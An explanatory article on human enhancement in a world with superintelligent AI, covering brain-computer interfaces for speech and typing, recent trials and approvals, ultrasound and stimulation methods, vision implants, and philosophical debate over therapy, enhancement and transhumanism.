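# Human enhancement under superintelligence: brain implants, new senses and direct links between minds

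## What the enhancements are and why superintelligence matters to them

Human enhancement is the use of technology to give people abilities beyond the normal human range, whereas therapy restores abilities lost to illness or injury. Enhancements include drugs, surgery and genetic changes. Those that affect mental life most deeply act directly on the brain: implanted computers, senses that humans naturally lack, and links that carry signals from one brain to another. Nearly all working brain implants in 2026 are medical devices for people with conditions such as paralysis, deafness or lost speech.

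Superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all cognitive work, could widen that range a great deal. Designing an electrode that the body tolerates and working out which pattern of brain activity goes with which word are both research problems. AI that solved such problems far better than people can might remove most of the technical obstacles. Which changes to the brain and body could people then have, and what would decide whether they were free to choose them?

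### How a device exchanges signals with the brain

The human brain contains roughly 86 billion neurons, cells that pass electrical and chemical signals to one another. A neuron may receive input from thousands of others. When the combined input pushes the voltage across its outer membrane past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a pulse in which the voltage jumps by about a tenth of a volt and drops back within a millisecond or two. The spike runs down the neuron's output fibre and releases chemicals that make the next neurons more or less likely to fire. One neuron's spikes all look much alike, so the information lies mostly in which neurons fire, how often, and when.

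Much of what people perceive, plan and say depends on the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which is only a few millimetres thick. Its areas have different functions. One strip controls movement, including that of the lips and tongue, while an area at the back handles vision. What an implant can do therefore depends largely on where surgeons place it.

An electrode is a conductor that carries electrical signals between tissue and a machine. It can record the small voltage changes that active neurons produce. A fine electrode inside the cortex can detect the spikes of single neurons close to its tip. An electrode on the brain's surface picks up the summed activity of many thousands of cells, and one on the scalp gets a blurred average over millions. Recording in more detail generally requires more surgery. Electrodes can also stimulate the brain by passing a current that makes nearby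 neurons fire. Magnetic pulses and ultrasound can change neural activity from outside the skull. Light can also change the activity of neurons that researchers have genetically altered.

A brain-computer interface, or BCI, is a device that records brain activity for a computer to use, stimulates the brain, or does both. A BCI inside the skull is a brain implant. Recording is more advanced than stimulation, partly because it is easier to check. Researchers ask a person to try to say a known word and adjust the decoder, the program that turns brain activity into words or movements, until its output matches. Stimulation can often be checked only against the person's own report of what it felt like, and each pulse excites every responsive neuron nearby, whatever its role.

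Speech implants show how far recording brain signals has come. Their users include people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) described one man who used his implant every day for two years without researchers present. In November, *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that a computer turned a 46-year-old man's brain signals directly into intelligible speech, and that a 58-year-old trained singer managed a musical scale. These results come from individual patients, and they restore an ability each patient once had.

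### Therapy and enhancement

If a healthy person used the same implant to dictate silently in a meeting, it would be an enhancement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015, revised November 2025) defines enhancement as a biomedical intervention that improves human form or functioning beyond what health requires. Its central conclusion is that there are "no enhancement technologies per se", only enhancing uses. For example, the same ankle surgery that treats an injured cyclist would enhance a healthy one who wants a competitive edge.

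Where, then, does health end? The entry sets out three ways of drawing the line, each with a weakness:

- Leave it to the medical profession, so that treatment is whatever doctors endorse as treatment. But doctors have often redefined new problems as medical ones.
- Compare the patient with what people of similar age and sex can normally do. Vaccines then look like enhancements, since they can raise resistance to disease above the normal level.
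- Require a diagnosable disease. That handles many vaccines better, but it is not hard to coin a new diagnosis when there is demand for one.

Bostrom and Roache (2008), in *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement*, add cases that no definition sorts neatly. Suppose a treatment gives an 80-year-old the stamina, eyesight and reaction time he had in his twenties. It restores abilities he once had, but also takes him far beyond what is normal for his age. Or suppose a neurological disease lowers a woman's cognitive ability from two standard deviations above average to one. A cure that restores her earlier ability is therapy, while a drug that raises a man from a lifelong two standard deviations below average to one below is an enhancement. On an IQ scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, she finishes at 130 and he finishes at 85. Bostrom and Roache also ask how far inside the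 body a tool must be to count as an enhancement. Laser eye surgery seems to qualify, but glasses are doubtful, and a personal assistant who handles paperwork surely does not.

They take these puzzles to be a problem only for people who think therapy deserves support and enhancement does not. In policy, though, the puzzles also matter to insurers and regulators, who have to draw a line somewhere. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, therapy and enhancement remain different uses even when one technology serves both. For brain devices, comparison with normal ability is the most practical of the three tests because it gives a clear answer in extreme cases. No human has ever seen infrared light unaided, so a sense of infrared goes beyond normal ability by any measure. Even then, one device can serve both uses, since a visual implant for a blind person takes its picture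 from a camera that need not be limited to the colours other people see.

Enhancements will therefore tend to arrive as treatments. The encyclopedia predicts that developers will find a therapeutic use for almost anything, which shifts the policy problem from the invention of a device to its later use by healthy people. It notes that some non-invasive brain stimulation is an exception, because researchers tried it on healthy volunteers before patients. The BCI company Paradromics fits the usual pattern. In September 2026 it announced that the first person to receive its implant, a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease, had used it to talk with her grandchildren by phone. The same announcement describes its platform as designed to "restore and enhance human capabilities".

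### Transhumanism

Transhumanism is a movement that favours human enhancement. Bostrom (2003), in *Transhumanist Values*, describes it as loosely defined and concerned with the opportunities that technology opens for enhancing the human condition and the human organism. Its supporters regard human nature as unfinished and hope that people will eventually become "posthuman", with far greater capacities than anyone has now. The transhumanist organisation Humanity+, in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, counts research on brain-computer interfaces among the fields that matter most to these aims.

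Bostrom's argument starts from the narrowness of human experience. Some animals have sonar or a magnetic sense, and he sees no fundamental obstacle to giving people a sense of infrared or radio, or even "some kind of telepathic sense" through radio transmitters connected to the brain. There may be very good ways of living outside the present human range that people cannot now judge, much as a chimpanzee cannot judge what it would be like to have human ambitions. Yet some of these posthuman goods could already be among a person's values without the person knowing it. Bostrom bases this claim on a theory from the philosopher David Lewis, which holds that something is a value for you if you would want to want it once you were fully acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible.

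This is a decent argument for exploring, but it is much weaker as advice to any particular person, because the ignorance that makes exploration worthwhile also makes it hard for them to know what they are agreeing to. Bostrom replies that people should go in small steps and learn from those who went earlier. That helps only if the early steps are survivable and the people who took them can still describe the change to those who have not.

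He also attaches conditions. People should decide for themselves which enhancements to use, if any, which is part of what transhumanists call morphological freedom. Another person's disgust is normally no reason to stop them, although substantial effects on others may be. Ideally everyone should have the opportunity, not just a small elite. He lists wider inequality and the erosion of human relationships among the possible results.

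### Technological maturity and autopotency

In 2003 Bostrom mentioned superintelligent machines mainly as one prospect among several, but two decades later he treated them as the route to human enhancement. *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) supposes that humanity develops superintelligence safely and uses it well, and that human nature then becomes "fully malleable". In *The path to utopia* (2024), an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, the host asked him whether humanity could get there without superintelligent AI. He answered that in principle it could get most of the way by writing separate software for every intellectual task in the economy, but he thought it far easier to build one AI that can learn them all.

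The end point of that process is technological maturity, which ToSummarise's *New Book Summary* of *Deep Utopia* describes as a state in which control over nature is close to the maximum possible. It would bring autopotency, the power to modify oneself and one's inner states. An autopotent person could remove a craving or make a dull subject absorbing. Hammerton's (2024) review of the book highlights a stronger example, AI-directed brain editing that would put new knowledge and skills into a mind without study. In his *Book Review*, Scott Alexander imagines someone who regrets learning whether God exists, has the knowledge erased, and then has their intelligence lowered so that they cannot work it out again.

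All this rests on several assumptions, some safer than others. One is Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. The encyclopedia entry *Technological completion conjecture* describes it as the claim that humanity will eventually obtain every capability that the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological work does not cease. The conjecture gives no date, and an article in The Independent on Bostrom's ideas placed technological maturity anywhere from years to millennia away. The conjecture also leaves open which capabilities physics allows. Anaesthetics and head injuries show that physical intervention can change a mind, but it is less certain that intervention could install a language. Learning alters connections between neurons in a pattern that differs from one brain to the next, so installing a language would require finding and adjusting an enormous number of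 connections in a particular person without damaging what was there before.

Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that the book "brackets" the problems of making AI do what people intend, governing its use, and treating digital minds properly, so that he could consider what comes afterwards. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, lists the resulting assumptions as total peace, vast wealth, and permanent control over AI that does everything better than people. This is a fair simplification for a book about the meaning of life, but it removes most of the difficulty of securing the freedom to choose an enhancement, because a technology that lets people rewrite their own desires would also let someone else rewrite them. Autopotency therefore requires both the technology and a political arrangement that keeps each person in control of how it is used on them.

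Some limits would remain even at maturity. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, Schwitzgebel (2025) names two that Bostrom acknowledges but, in Schwitzgebel's view, underrates. Not everyone can come first, and nobody can control other people unless they are a despot. He also argues from evolution that if some beings copy themselves faster than others and pass on the traits that help them do so, their numbers will grow until resources run short, and everyone else will have to compete with them. He offers this as a guess about the long run, and a world government able to limit copying might prevent it. The first two limits would remain either way. A memory implant bought to outperform colleagues loses that advantage once they have one too, and a link between two minds needs the consent of both.

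### The range of options

Superintelligence might also bring longevity treatment, gene editing and mind uploading, which means reproducing a particular brain's computations in a computer. The four options below all move signals into or out of a living brain.

| Option | What it would add | Closest thing in 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading from the brain | Speech, writing and control of machines without moving a muscle | Implants that turn attempted speech into text or a voice for people with ALS | Electrodes reach a tiny share of the brain's neurons, and the best ones require surgery |
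| Writing to the brain | Sensations, moods and perhaps knowledge that bypass eyes and ears | Cochlear implants, which restore some hearing by stimulating the auditory nerve; deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease | Stimulation excites neurons in bulk, and researchers do not know the patterns behind complex thoughts |
| New senses | Perception of infrared, magnetic north or radio signals | Wearable devices that turn a compass heading into vibrations on the skin; rats with infrared detectors connected to the cortex | The brain must learn what the signal means, through a channel that often has other work to do |
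| Brain-to-brain links | Communication without speech or text | Laboratory tests that pass simple signals, such as a yes-or-no choice, between people by scalp recording and magnetic stimulation | All the limits of reading and writing together, and no two brains use the same code |

Better engineering would help with some of these obstacles more than others. A superintelligence might fully solve the problem of making electrodes thinner and more numerous. It could also design better training for a new sense, but the person would still have to go through it at whatever pace an adult brain can change. Because two brains share no common code, linking them may require a translator that learns both, and that would mean long and intimate recordings of two people who have each agreed to it.

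## Reading signals from the brain

Reading brain signals is the most advanced of the four options. Links between brains depend on it, since a device has to decode signals from one brain before it can pass anything to another. So far, reading works best for movement and speech, where the decoder's output is easy to check.

### From a spike to a word

Suppose a man with ALS tries to say "water". The neurons that once directed his lips, tongue and larynx still fire, but their signals no longer reach the muscles. An electrode within about a tenth of a millimetre of one of these neurons picks up each spike as a dip of perhaps a ten-thousandth of a volt, a thousandth of the voltage jump inside the cell. An amplifier strengthens the signal and a chip measures it some 30,000 times a second.

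Software then reduces this data to features, a few numbers that summarise what each electrode has just picked up. A common one is how often the voltage crossed a set threshold in the last 20 milliseconds, which is a rough count of nearby spikes. Another is the signal's power in the frequency range where spikes occur. With 256 electrodes and both features from each, the decoder receives 512 numbers fifty times a second.

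A decoder for a cursor can be simple. It can calculate the cursor's horizontal speed as a weighted sum:

v = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Here each f is the amount by which one feature exceeds its usual level, and each w is a weight. Vertical speed has its own weights. To find the weights, researchers ask the person to try to follow a moving target, then choose those that best reproduce the target's path.

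Speech takes more work. A neural network estimates, many times a second, how likely it is that the man is attempting each of the roughly 40 basic sounds of English. A language model, which has learned from large amounts of text which words tend to follow which, then helps to choose among the sentences those sounds could form. The decoder picks the word sequence W with the highest value of

log P(signals | W) + α log P(W)

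The left-hand term is high when the recorded signals fit the sounds of W, and the right-hand term is high when W is likely English. The number α sets how heavily the decoder relies on the language model. Using the language model corrects many sentences in which the network confused "p" with "b". It also makes the remaining mistakes harder to spot, because the decoder tends to replace an unusual word with a common one that fits.

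The user therefore has to check the result. He can accept or correct a sentence on the screen, and he can steer against a cursor that drifts. Sentences he confirms also help retrain the decoder, which needs frequent retraining because electrodes shift slightly in the tissue and the signals change from day to day. Researchers usually score speech decoders by word error rate, which is the number of words the decoder substitutes, omits or adds, divided by the number of words the person meant to say.

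### Detail, coverage and surgery

No existing method records single neurons across the whole brain. A neuron's spikes fade into the background noise within a fraction of a millimetre, and the skull, which conducts electricity poorly, blurs the summed signal that reaches the scalp. The start-up Aleph calls this blur fundamental in *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) and notes that even millions of scalp sensors would not remove it. Better software could extract somewhat more information from scalp recordings, but even a superintelligence could not recover signals that cancelled out before reaching the scalp.

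| Method | Where it sits | What it detects | Coverage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penetrating electrodes | Inside the cortex | Spikes of single neurons | A few millimetres of cortex per array | Open surgery and some tissue damage |
| Surface grid | On the cortex or its outer covering | Summed activity of thousands of neurons | Several centimetres of cortex | Open surgery, though nothing enters the tissue |
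| Blood-vessel implant | In a large vein beside the cortex | Summed activity of many neurons | Cortex close to the vein | Few electrodes, and drugs to prevent clots |
| EEG (electroencephalography) | On the scalp | An average over millions of neurons | Much of the cortex | Very little detail |
| fMRI (functional magnetic resonance imaging) | In a scanner around the head | Changes in blood oxygen, in blocks a few millimetres wide | The whole brain | A room-sized machine and a delay of seconds |
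| Functional ultrasound | On or near the brain, usually through an opening in the skull | Changes in blood flow, down to about a tenth of a millimetre | Centimetres deep | A delay of seconds, and the skull distorts sound |

The devices in use differ widely in how many electrodes they have. A review for clinicians, *Brain-computer interface*, describes a penetrating array with 96 electrodes, which surgeons first implanted in a person in 2004. The review also describes Synchron's Stentrode, a mesh tube with 16 electrodes that doctors thread into a vein above the motor cortex. Neuralink's implant has over 1,000 electrodes on threads finer than a hair, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*.

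Aleph estimates that even a thousand electrodes cover no more than 0.001% of the brain, which is generous. If each electrode picks up a few neurons, together they record a few thousand out of 86 billion, or fewer than one in ten million. Such a small sample can still control a cursor because neurons in the motor cortex work in groups, and recording a few of them reveals much of what the group is doing. A memory or an argument involves areas all over the brain, so there is no reason to expect one small patch to reveal as much about it.

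Neural recording has expanded steadily but slowly. In *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, Stevenson and Kording (2011) examined 56 studies from five decades and found that the number of neurons recorded at once had doubled about every 7.4 years. At that pace, going from 1,000 neurons to 86 billion would take another 26 doublings, or roughly 195 years.

Optical recording in animals has already outpaced this trend. Demas and colleagues (2021) used a microscope to record about a million neurons at once in a mouse's cortex, at around two images a second. That required genetically altered neurons and a window in the skull, and light does not travel far through the much larger human brain. Superintelligence might speed up the search for a method that works in people, but extra electrodes still need wiring and power, and the heat they give off can damage tissue. More electrodes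 also do not guarantee more useful information, so Paradromics has proposed a benchmark, SONIC, that scores implants in bits per second.

### Speech and typing

Before 2020, people with implants communicated by moving a cursor or clicking through letters on a screen. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a review of research trends, describes the later shift to decoding attempted speech. In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, Willett, Kunz, Fan and colleagues (2023) decoded the attempted speech of a woman with ALS who could no longer speak intelligibly. After she had attempted about ten thousand practice sentences, their decoder could choose among 125,000 words, enough for nearly all everyday English, but it got about one word in four wrong. The team also found that signals for the lips, tongue and jaw are mixed together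 in a small patch of cortex, so electrodes covering a few millimetres can pick up all of them.

In the same issue of *Nature*, Metzger and colleagues (2023) reported a faster system that used a surface grid in a woman who had lost her speech to a stroke. The system's vocabulary was much smaller.

Card, Wairagkar, Iacobacci and colleagues (2024), in *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis*, then cut the error rate to about a tenth of Willett's. They placed 256 electrodes in the speech motor cortex of a man with ALS, twice as many as Willett's team had in that region. After half an hour of practice he could use a 50-word vocabulary almost without error.

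A UC Davis patient used his brain implant at home for two years. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* reports that he communicated 183,060 sentences in more than 3,800 hours of use and kept a full-time job. When he copied words from a screen, the decoder got over 99% of them right. In daily life he rated 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct, which is probably the better guide to what a user can expect.

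People can also type with a brain implant. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes one that decodes attempted finger movements on an ordinary keyboard layout. One participant had ALS and the other a spinal cord injury. The underlying study, *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026), found that 30 practice sentences could be enough to calibrate the implant.

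The faster typist, who had the spinal cord injury, attempted 30 distinct movements, three for each finger, according to *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*. With practice, his speed rose from 30–40 characters a minute to 110. The researchers recalibrated the decoder daily but never changed its design, and its accuracy stayed level as he sped up. Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from him learning a skill, even though he could not move his fingers.

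| Study | Participant | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | Woman with ALS | 125,000 words | 62 | 23.8% |
| Metzger and colleagues, 2023 | Woman who had a stroke | 1,024 words | 78 | About 25% |
| Card and colleagues, 2024 | Man with ALS | 125,000 words | About 32 | 2.5% |
| *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* | The same man, at home | 125,000 words | 56 | Under 1% when copying text |
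| *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* | Faster of two typists, a man with a spinal cord injury | Keyboard | 22 | 1.6% |

For comparison, the review of research trends gives 36 words a minute for typing on a smartphone and 160 for conversation. The best speech implants are therefore faster than smartphone typing but much slower than talking, so the benefit to a healthy user would be silent, hands-free communication rather than speed.

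Text also makes conversation awkward, because the other person has to wait for each sentence. In 2025, Littlejohn, Cho, Liu and colleagues decoded the speech of the woman from Metzger's study in steps of 80 milliseconds, so that a synthetic voice began within about a second of her attempt to speak (*A streaming brain-to-voice neuroprosthesis to restore naturalistic communication*). Wairagkar, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues cut the processing delay to about 10 milliseconds for the man from Card's study and let him change his pitch (*An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis*, 2025). But listeners who wrote down what they heard got about 44% of the words wrong. When the system produces sound immediately, a language model can't use the rest of the sentence to correct earlier words, so it helps much less. The direct brain-to-voice results that The Straits Times reported in November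 2026 suggest that intelligibility is improving despite this limitation.

All these systems decode an attempt to speak. A healthy person who attempted to speak would speak aloud, so silent dictation requires decoding inner speech, the words people say in their heads. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa, Kamdar and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of inner speech in four people with paralysis. When they imagined saying sentences, their brain activity was a weaker version of the activity during attempted speech. The decoder got up to 74% of the words right with a 125,000-word vocabulary.

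The researchers could also detect numbers when a task led participants to count silently, which is one reason inner speech matters to the debate over mental privacy law. As a safeguard, they built a decoder that stayed off until the user imagined an unusual password, which it recognised more than 98% of the time. This was far from general mind reading, since participants imagined sentences on cue and attempts to decode freer thoughts produced little that made sense.

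### Trials and approvals in late 2026

Neuralink has the largest group of users among the US companies. Its first participant, Noland Arbaugh, had been paralysed from the neck down for eight years and used a stick in his mouth to operate a computer. In January 2024 a surgeon removed a circle of his skull and a robot sewed the implant's threads into his motor cortex, as Vance recounts in *The Merge*. The company now reports more than 30 participants, including seven who had surgery in London between October and December 2025.

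In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave Neuralink permission to start a trial called LINK, which the company describes as the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the United States. An early feasibility study tests whether a device works and seems safe in a few people, while a pivotal trial provides the main evidence for an application to sell it. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the permission covers only the trial. The implant remains investigational, and even a successful trial would not automatically let Neuralink market it. The company has said that people with ALS may be eligible, but it did not give the trial's size or length in its announcement.

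Paradromics is at an earlier stage. It completed its first long-term implantation in June 2026, as part of a feasibility study at three US hospitals. In October the FDA allowed it to recruit across the country by dropping a rule that participants live within four hours' drive of a site.

On 13 March 2026, China's regulator approved NEO, an implant from the company Neuracle that helps people with paralysis grasp objects. Fudan University's *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) calls it the first implantable BCI in the highest-risk device class to receive market approval anywhere. The claim excludes deep brain stimulators and cochlear implants, which have been on sale for decades but do not decode what a person is trying to do. The first patient to receive NEO outside a trial had surgery in Shanghai in July.

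NEO does a much simpler task than the speech implants. Its electrodes rest on the brain's protective outer covering, and it turns an attempt to move the hand into a command for a robotic glove (China Daily, *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients*, 2026). Doctors tested it on 32 patients before approval. It was probably easier to approve because its output is simple and its electrodes never touch the brain. A second Chinese implant, made by NeuroXess, entered a fast-track review in July but did not yet have approval (Qi, *China's first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway*, 2026).

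*From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* lists the US FDA's 2025 clearance of a surface grid from Precision Neuroscience among the field's recent milestones. The clearance allows the grid to stay in place for up to 30 days, which is long enough for brain mapping around surgery but too short for a device that someone lives with. No regulator has approved a speech implant, or any implant that reads brain signals for use in healthy people.

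### Ultrasound through the skull

Few healthy people are likely to accept brain surgery for a modest benefit, so several companies want to read the brain from outside. Ultrasound is attractive because it can image large parts of the brain in fine detail. Most ultrasound methods detect blood flow. When neurons become more active, nearby vessels widen and deliver more blood, and sound waves that bounce off the moving red blood cells reveal the change.

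Blood flow, however, starts to rise about a second after neurons fire and takes several seconds to peak. Someone speaking at 160 words a minute says a dozen words in that time, and the words' effects on blood flow overlap. This delay comes from the body, so a better scanner would not remove it. Blood flow may still be enough to identify a mood, a picture someone is looking at or the general topic of a thought. MindEye, the project that inspired Aleph, reconstructed images people were viewing by using fMRI, which also depends on blood flow.

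In June 2026 Aleph published what it believes is the most detailed image yet of the blood vessels in a living human brain, made with ultrasound through an intact skull. Aleph infused tiny gas bubbles into the bloodstream for four minutes. The bubbles reflect sound strongly, and because they were sparse, software could locate the centre of each one far more precisely than the wavelength of the sound would normally allow. Combining millions of these positions produced a map of the vessels. Aleph says the map's resolution by volume is 100 times finer than that of a comparable CT scan.

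The image is impressive, but it shows where blood flows, not which neurons are active, and nobody decoded anything from it. A wearable device would have to work without injected bubbles and rely on red blood cells, which scatter sound much more weakly. Aleph acknowledges that its method for getting finer detail works only with bubbles, but it hopes that machine learning on a large dataset will recover the weaker signal. Superintelligence could help a great deal with this, provided the information is still in the signal after it passes through the skull.

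Merge Labs, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, wants to make neurons themselves easier to detect. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* reports that the company has raised $252 million to combine ultrasound with proteins that would make neurons' activity detectable by ultrasound. A protein that responded directly to firing could avoid the delay that comes from measuring blood flow, which lags behind firing. The device might sit on the brain's outer covering at first and move outside the head later.

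The company has not explained how it would get the proteins into the brain. Core Memory presumes the company would use gene therapy, but no current therapy spreads widely enough, and a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Co-founder Alex Blania expects the work to take many years. The plan would also replace an operation with a genetic change to brain cells. Surgeons can at least partly undo the operation, but the genetic change may be permanent, so calling the plan "non-invasive" would understate its effect on the brain.

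### Safety for patients and for healthy people

*Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, October 2026) reviews the safety evidence. The largest record it describes comes from BrainGate, a US research programme that uses penetrating arrays. The programme followed 14 people for a total of 12,203 days, or about 33 years, up to 2021. Investigators linked 68 adverse events to the device and classed six as serious. Just over half of the 68 were skin problems around the incision or the pedestal, a connector that sticks out through the scalp. No device-related infection inside the skull or deep in the tissue required a hospital stay, intravenous antibiotics or removal of the implant.

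Newer implants are wireless and have no pedestal, which should prevent many of the skin problems, but they still require an operation. Two BrainGate participants with earlier brain injuries had seizures four days after surgery, when they had missed some or all of their preventive medication. Another participant with a history of blood clots in the lungs developed a new one while doctors were withholding his anticoagulant.

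The Stentrode sits in a vein, which avoids opening the skull. In a trial of four people, scans after a year showed that the vein was not blocked and the device had barely moved. All eight side effects were mild, but participants had to take anti-clotting drugs throughout, and four people are too few to reveal an uncommon complication.

Implants also deteriorate with age. Researchers examined 980 electrodes removed from three people after 2.6 to 5.8 years and found damage to coatings, insulation and tips. The damage did not always match the electrodes' electrical performance, so an implant can work well even as it deteriorates. In *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces* (2026), Hahn and colleagues report that most arrays in 14 people could still be used to decode intended movement, in some cases for up to 7.3 years. Neuralink's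 thinner threads have been used in people for less time. Some of Arbaugh's pulled out of his cortex within weeks, and the company had to rewrite its software to restore his control of the cursor.

A woman in Utrecht used a surface implant at home for almost seven years, and for more than three of them it was her only way to start a conversation. Her control of it eventually became unreliable, although engineers found no fault in the device. Xing and colleagues treat such a loss of control as a safety problem in itself when the user has no alternative.

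The evidence is limited because many papers report on the same few people. The review cites a count of 165 publications from 1998 to 2023 about just 67 people. One man with ALS appears in Card's study, the voice study, the inner-speech study and the report on home use. Xing and colleagues conclude that the data cannot show which type of implant is safest.

A healthy volunteer would face much the same operation for far less benefit. For a person who cannot speak, communicating at 56 words a minute can restore work and family life, which may justify a serious risk. Someone who already talks at 160 words a minute could use the implant to communicate silently, but more slowly than by speaking.

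A healthy user would have some advantages over the BrainGate participants. Several complications in BrainGate arose partly from conditions that participants already had, and a healthy user could still talk if the implant failed. But a 25-year-old might live with the device for another 60 years, about eight times the age of the oldest arrays in Hahn's study, and would probably need several replacement operations. Safer surgery would make those operations easier to accept, but the user would still have little reason to get an implant while a phone does most of the same things.

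## Writing signals into the brain

A device can read the brain from a small sample of neurons, but it can't write a natural perception that way. It would have to make particular neurons fire at particular moments without activating their neighbours, which no device can yet do in a person.

The primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, is the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Some of its neurons respond mainly to vertical edges, while others nearby respond to horizontal or slanted ones. When a person sees a thin vertical line, the vertical-edge neurons fire and most of the rest stay quiet. A pulse from an electrode excites neurons of every kind together, a pattern the eyes would never produce. Current also acts most easily on neurons' output fibres, some of which come from cells further away, so it is hard to predict which neurons will fire.

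### Electricity, magnetism, sound and light

Electrodes inside the cortex stimulate it more precisely than electrodes on its surface. According to *Shape perception via a high-channel-count neuroprosthesis in monkey visual cortex* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020), an electrode inside the cortex activates neurons within a few tenths of a millimetre of its tip. One on the surface activates several millimetres of cortex and needs about a hundred times as much current, which limits how many surface electrodes can safely run at once.

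Magnetic stimulation needs no surgery. A coil held against the scalp produces a brief, rapidly changing magnetic field, which passes through the skull and induces a current in a patch of cortex a centimetre or more across. Doctors use the technique to treat depression, and stimulating the visual cortex this way can make people see flashes. The review *Brain–Computer Interfaces* describes a study that used such flashes to choose where to put implants in three blind volunteers.

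Focused ultrasound sends sound waves from many directions so that they meet at one point, where the pressure seems to act on channels in the neurons' membranes. The focus is a few millimetres wide and can be deeper in the brain than a magnetic coil can reach. At safe intensities, ultrasound mostly makes neurons somewhat more or less likely to fire, so it is much better suited to adjusting a region's activity than to sending a detailed message.

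Light offers the finest control over neurons. In optogenetics, a virus carries a gene into neurons so that they make a light-sensitive protein, which triggers a spike when light hits it. Researchers can restrict the gene to one type of neuron, and in mice they can aim light at individual cells. Mice trained to respond to stripes at one angle gave the same response when researchers used light to activate a small group of neurons tuned to that angle. Sonogenetics replaces the light-sensitive protein with one that responds to ultrasound, which could be delivered from outside the skull.

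| Method | Precision | What it requires | Use in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetrating electrodes | A few tenths of a millimetre | Open surgery, with electrodes in the tissue | Trials for vision and touch |
| Surface electrodes | Several millimetres | Open surgery | Trials for vision; brain mapping |
| Magnetic stimulation | A centimetre or more | A coil against the scalp | Treatment for depression |
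| Focused ultrasound | A few millimetres across, longer along the beam | A device on the head, usually aimed with a brain scan | Research |
| Optogenetics | Single neurons, in animals | A genetic change and a light source close to the cells | Tests in the eyes of blind people |
| Sonogenetics | One type of neuron within the ultrasound focus | A genetic change and a device on the head | None; animal research |

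### From a phosphene to an image

The primary visual cortex maps the visual field, with neighbouring patches handling neighbouring parts of the scene. A pulse at one point therefore produces a phosphene, a spot of light, at the matching place in the person's view. Chen and colleagues describe phosphenes as usually white or grey, and ranging from a pinpoint to about 2 centimetres across at arm's length. People who have been blind for decades see much the same spots as sighted people.

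A vision implant uses this map in reverse. A camera on glasses films the scene, a processor picks out its main features, and the implant stimulates the electrodes whose phosphenes appear in matching positions. If each electrode worked like a pixel, adding more would sharpen the picture.

Phosphenes, the spots of light people see when their visual cortex is stimulated, don't combine like pixels. *Percepts evoked by multi-electrode stimulation of human visual cortex* (Bosking, Oswalt and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of surface electrodes in 11 sighted patients who had them temporarily for epilepsy monitoring. Two electrodes less than 4 millimetres apart tended to produce a single phosphene, because the areas they excited overlapped. Three electrodes produced a consistent arrangement of spots, but it shifted, rotated or changed size from one trial to the next. Patients could tell some patterns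 apart, but none looked like a recognisable form.

Tracing a shape with electrodes works better than displaying it all at once. In *Dynamic stimulation of visual cortex produces form vision* (2020), researchers stimulated electrodes one after another to trace a letter across the visual cortex's map of the visual field. Blind and sighted participants could recognise letters traced this way, but not when researchers activated the electrodes together. Tracing an outline takes longer than flashing it, though, so the scene may have changed by the time the outline is complete.

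Penetrating electrodes can sit closer together without their phosphenes merging, but space still limits their number. *Multichannel stimulation module as a tool for animal studies* estimates that the exposed part of the primary visual cortex in one hemisphere has room for about 2,700 electrodes at half-millimetre spacing, equivalent to a grid of 52 by 52 dots. The exposed part is about a quarter of this cortex, and the rest lies in a deep fold. Simulations that Chen and colleagues cite suggest that a few hundred phosphenes are enough to recognise letters, while fluent reading may take thousands.

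Electrodes that reached into the fold would help, and superintelligence might design them. But Fine and Boynton (2024), in *A virtual patient simulation modeling the neural and perceptual effects*, argue that the organisation of the cortex will probably limit image quality for the foreseeable future. Their computer model of the visual cortex reproduces what participants in many earlier studies reported seeing. This is a strong reason to doubt that adding electrodes will be enough. The argument applies much less to stimulation with light, which can target neurons by type or even one by one, so a different method of stimulation may get past the limit.

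### Vision implants in monkeys and people

Chen and colleagues implanted 1,024 electrodes in each of two sighted monkeys, including 896 in the primary visual cortex. Before surgery, the monkeys had learned to recognise letters made of dots on a screen. The team then stimulated 8, 10 or 15 electrodes at once so that the resulting spots of light (phosphenes) formed one of two letters, and the monkey moved its eyes to a target to show which letter it saw. One monkey was right 81% of the time and the other 71%, compared with 50% for guessing.

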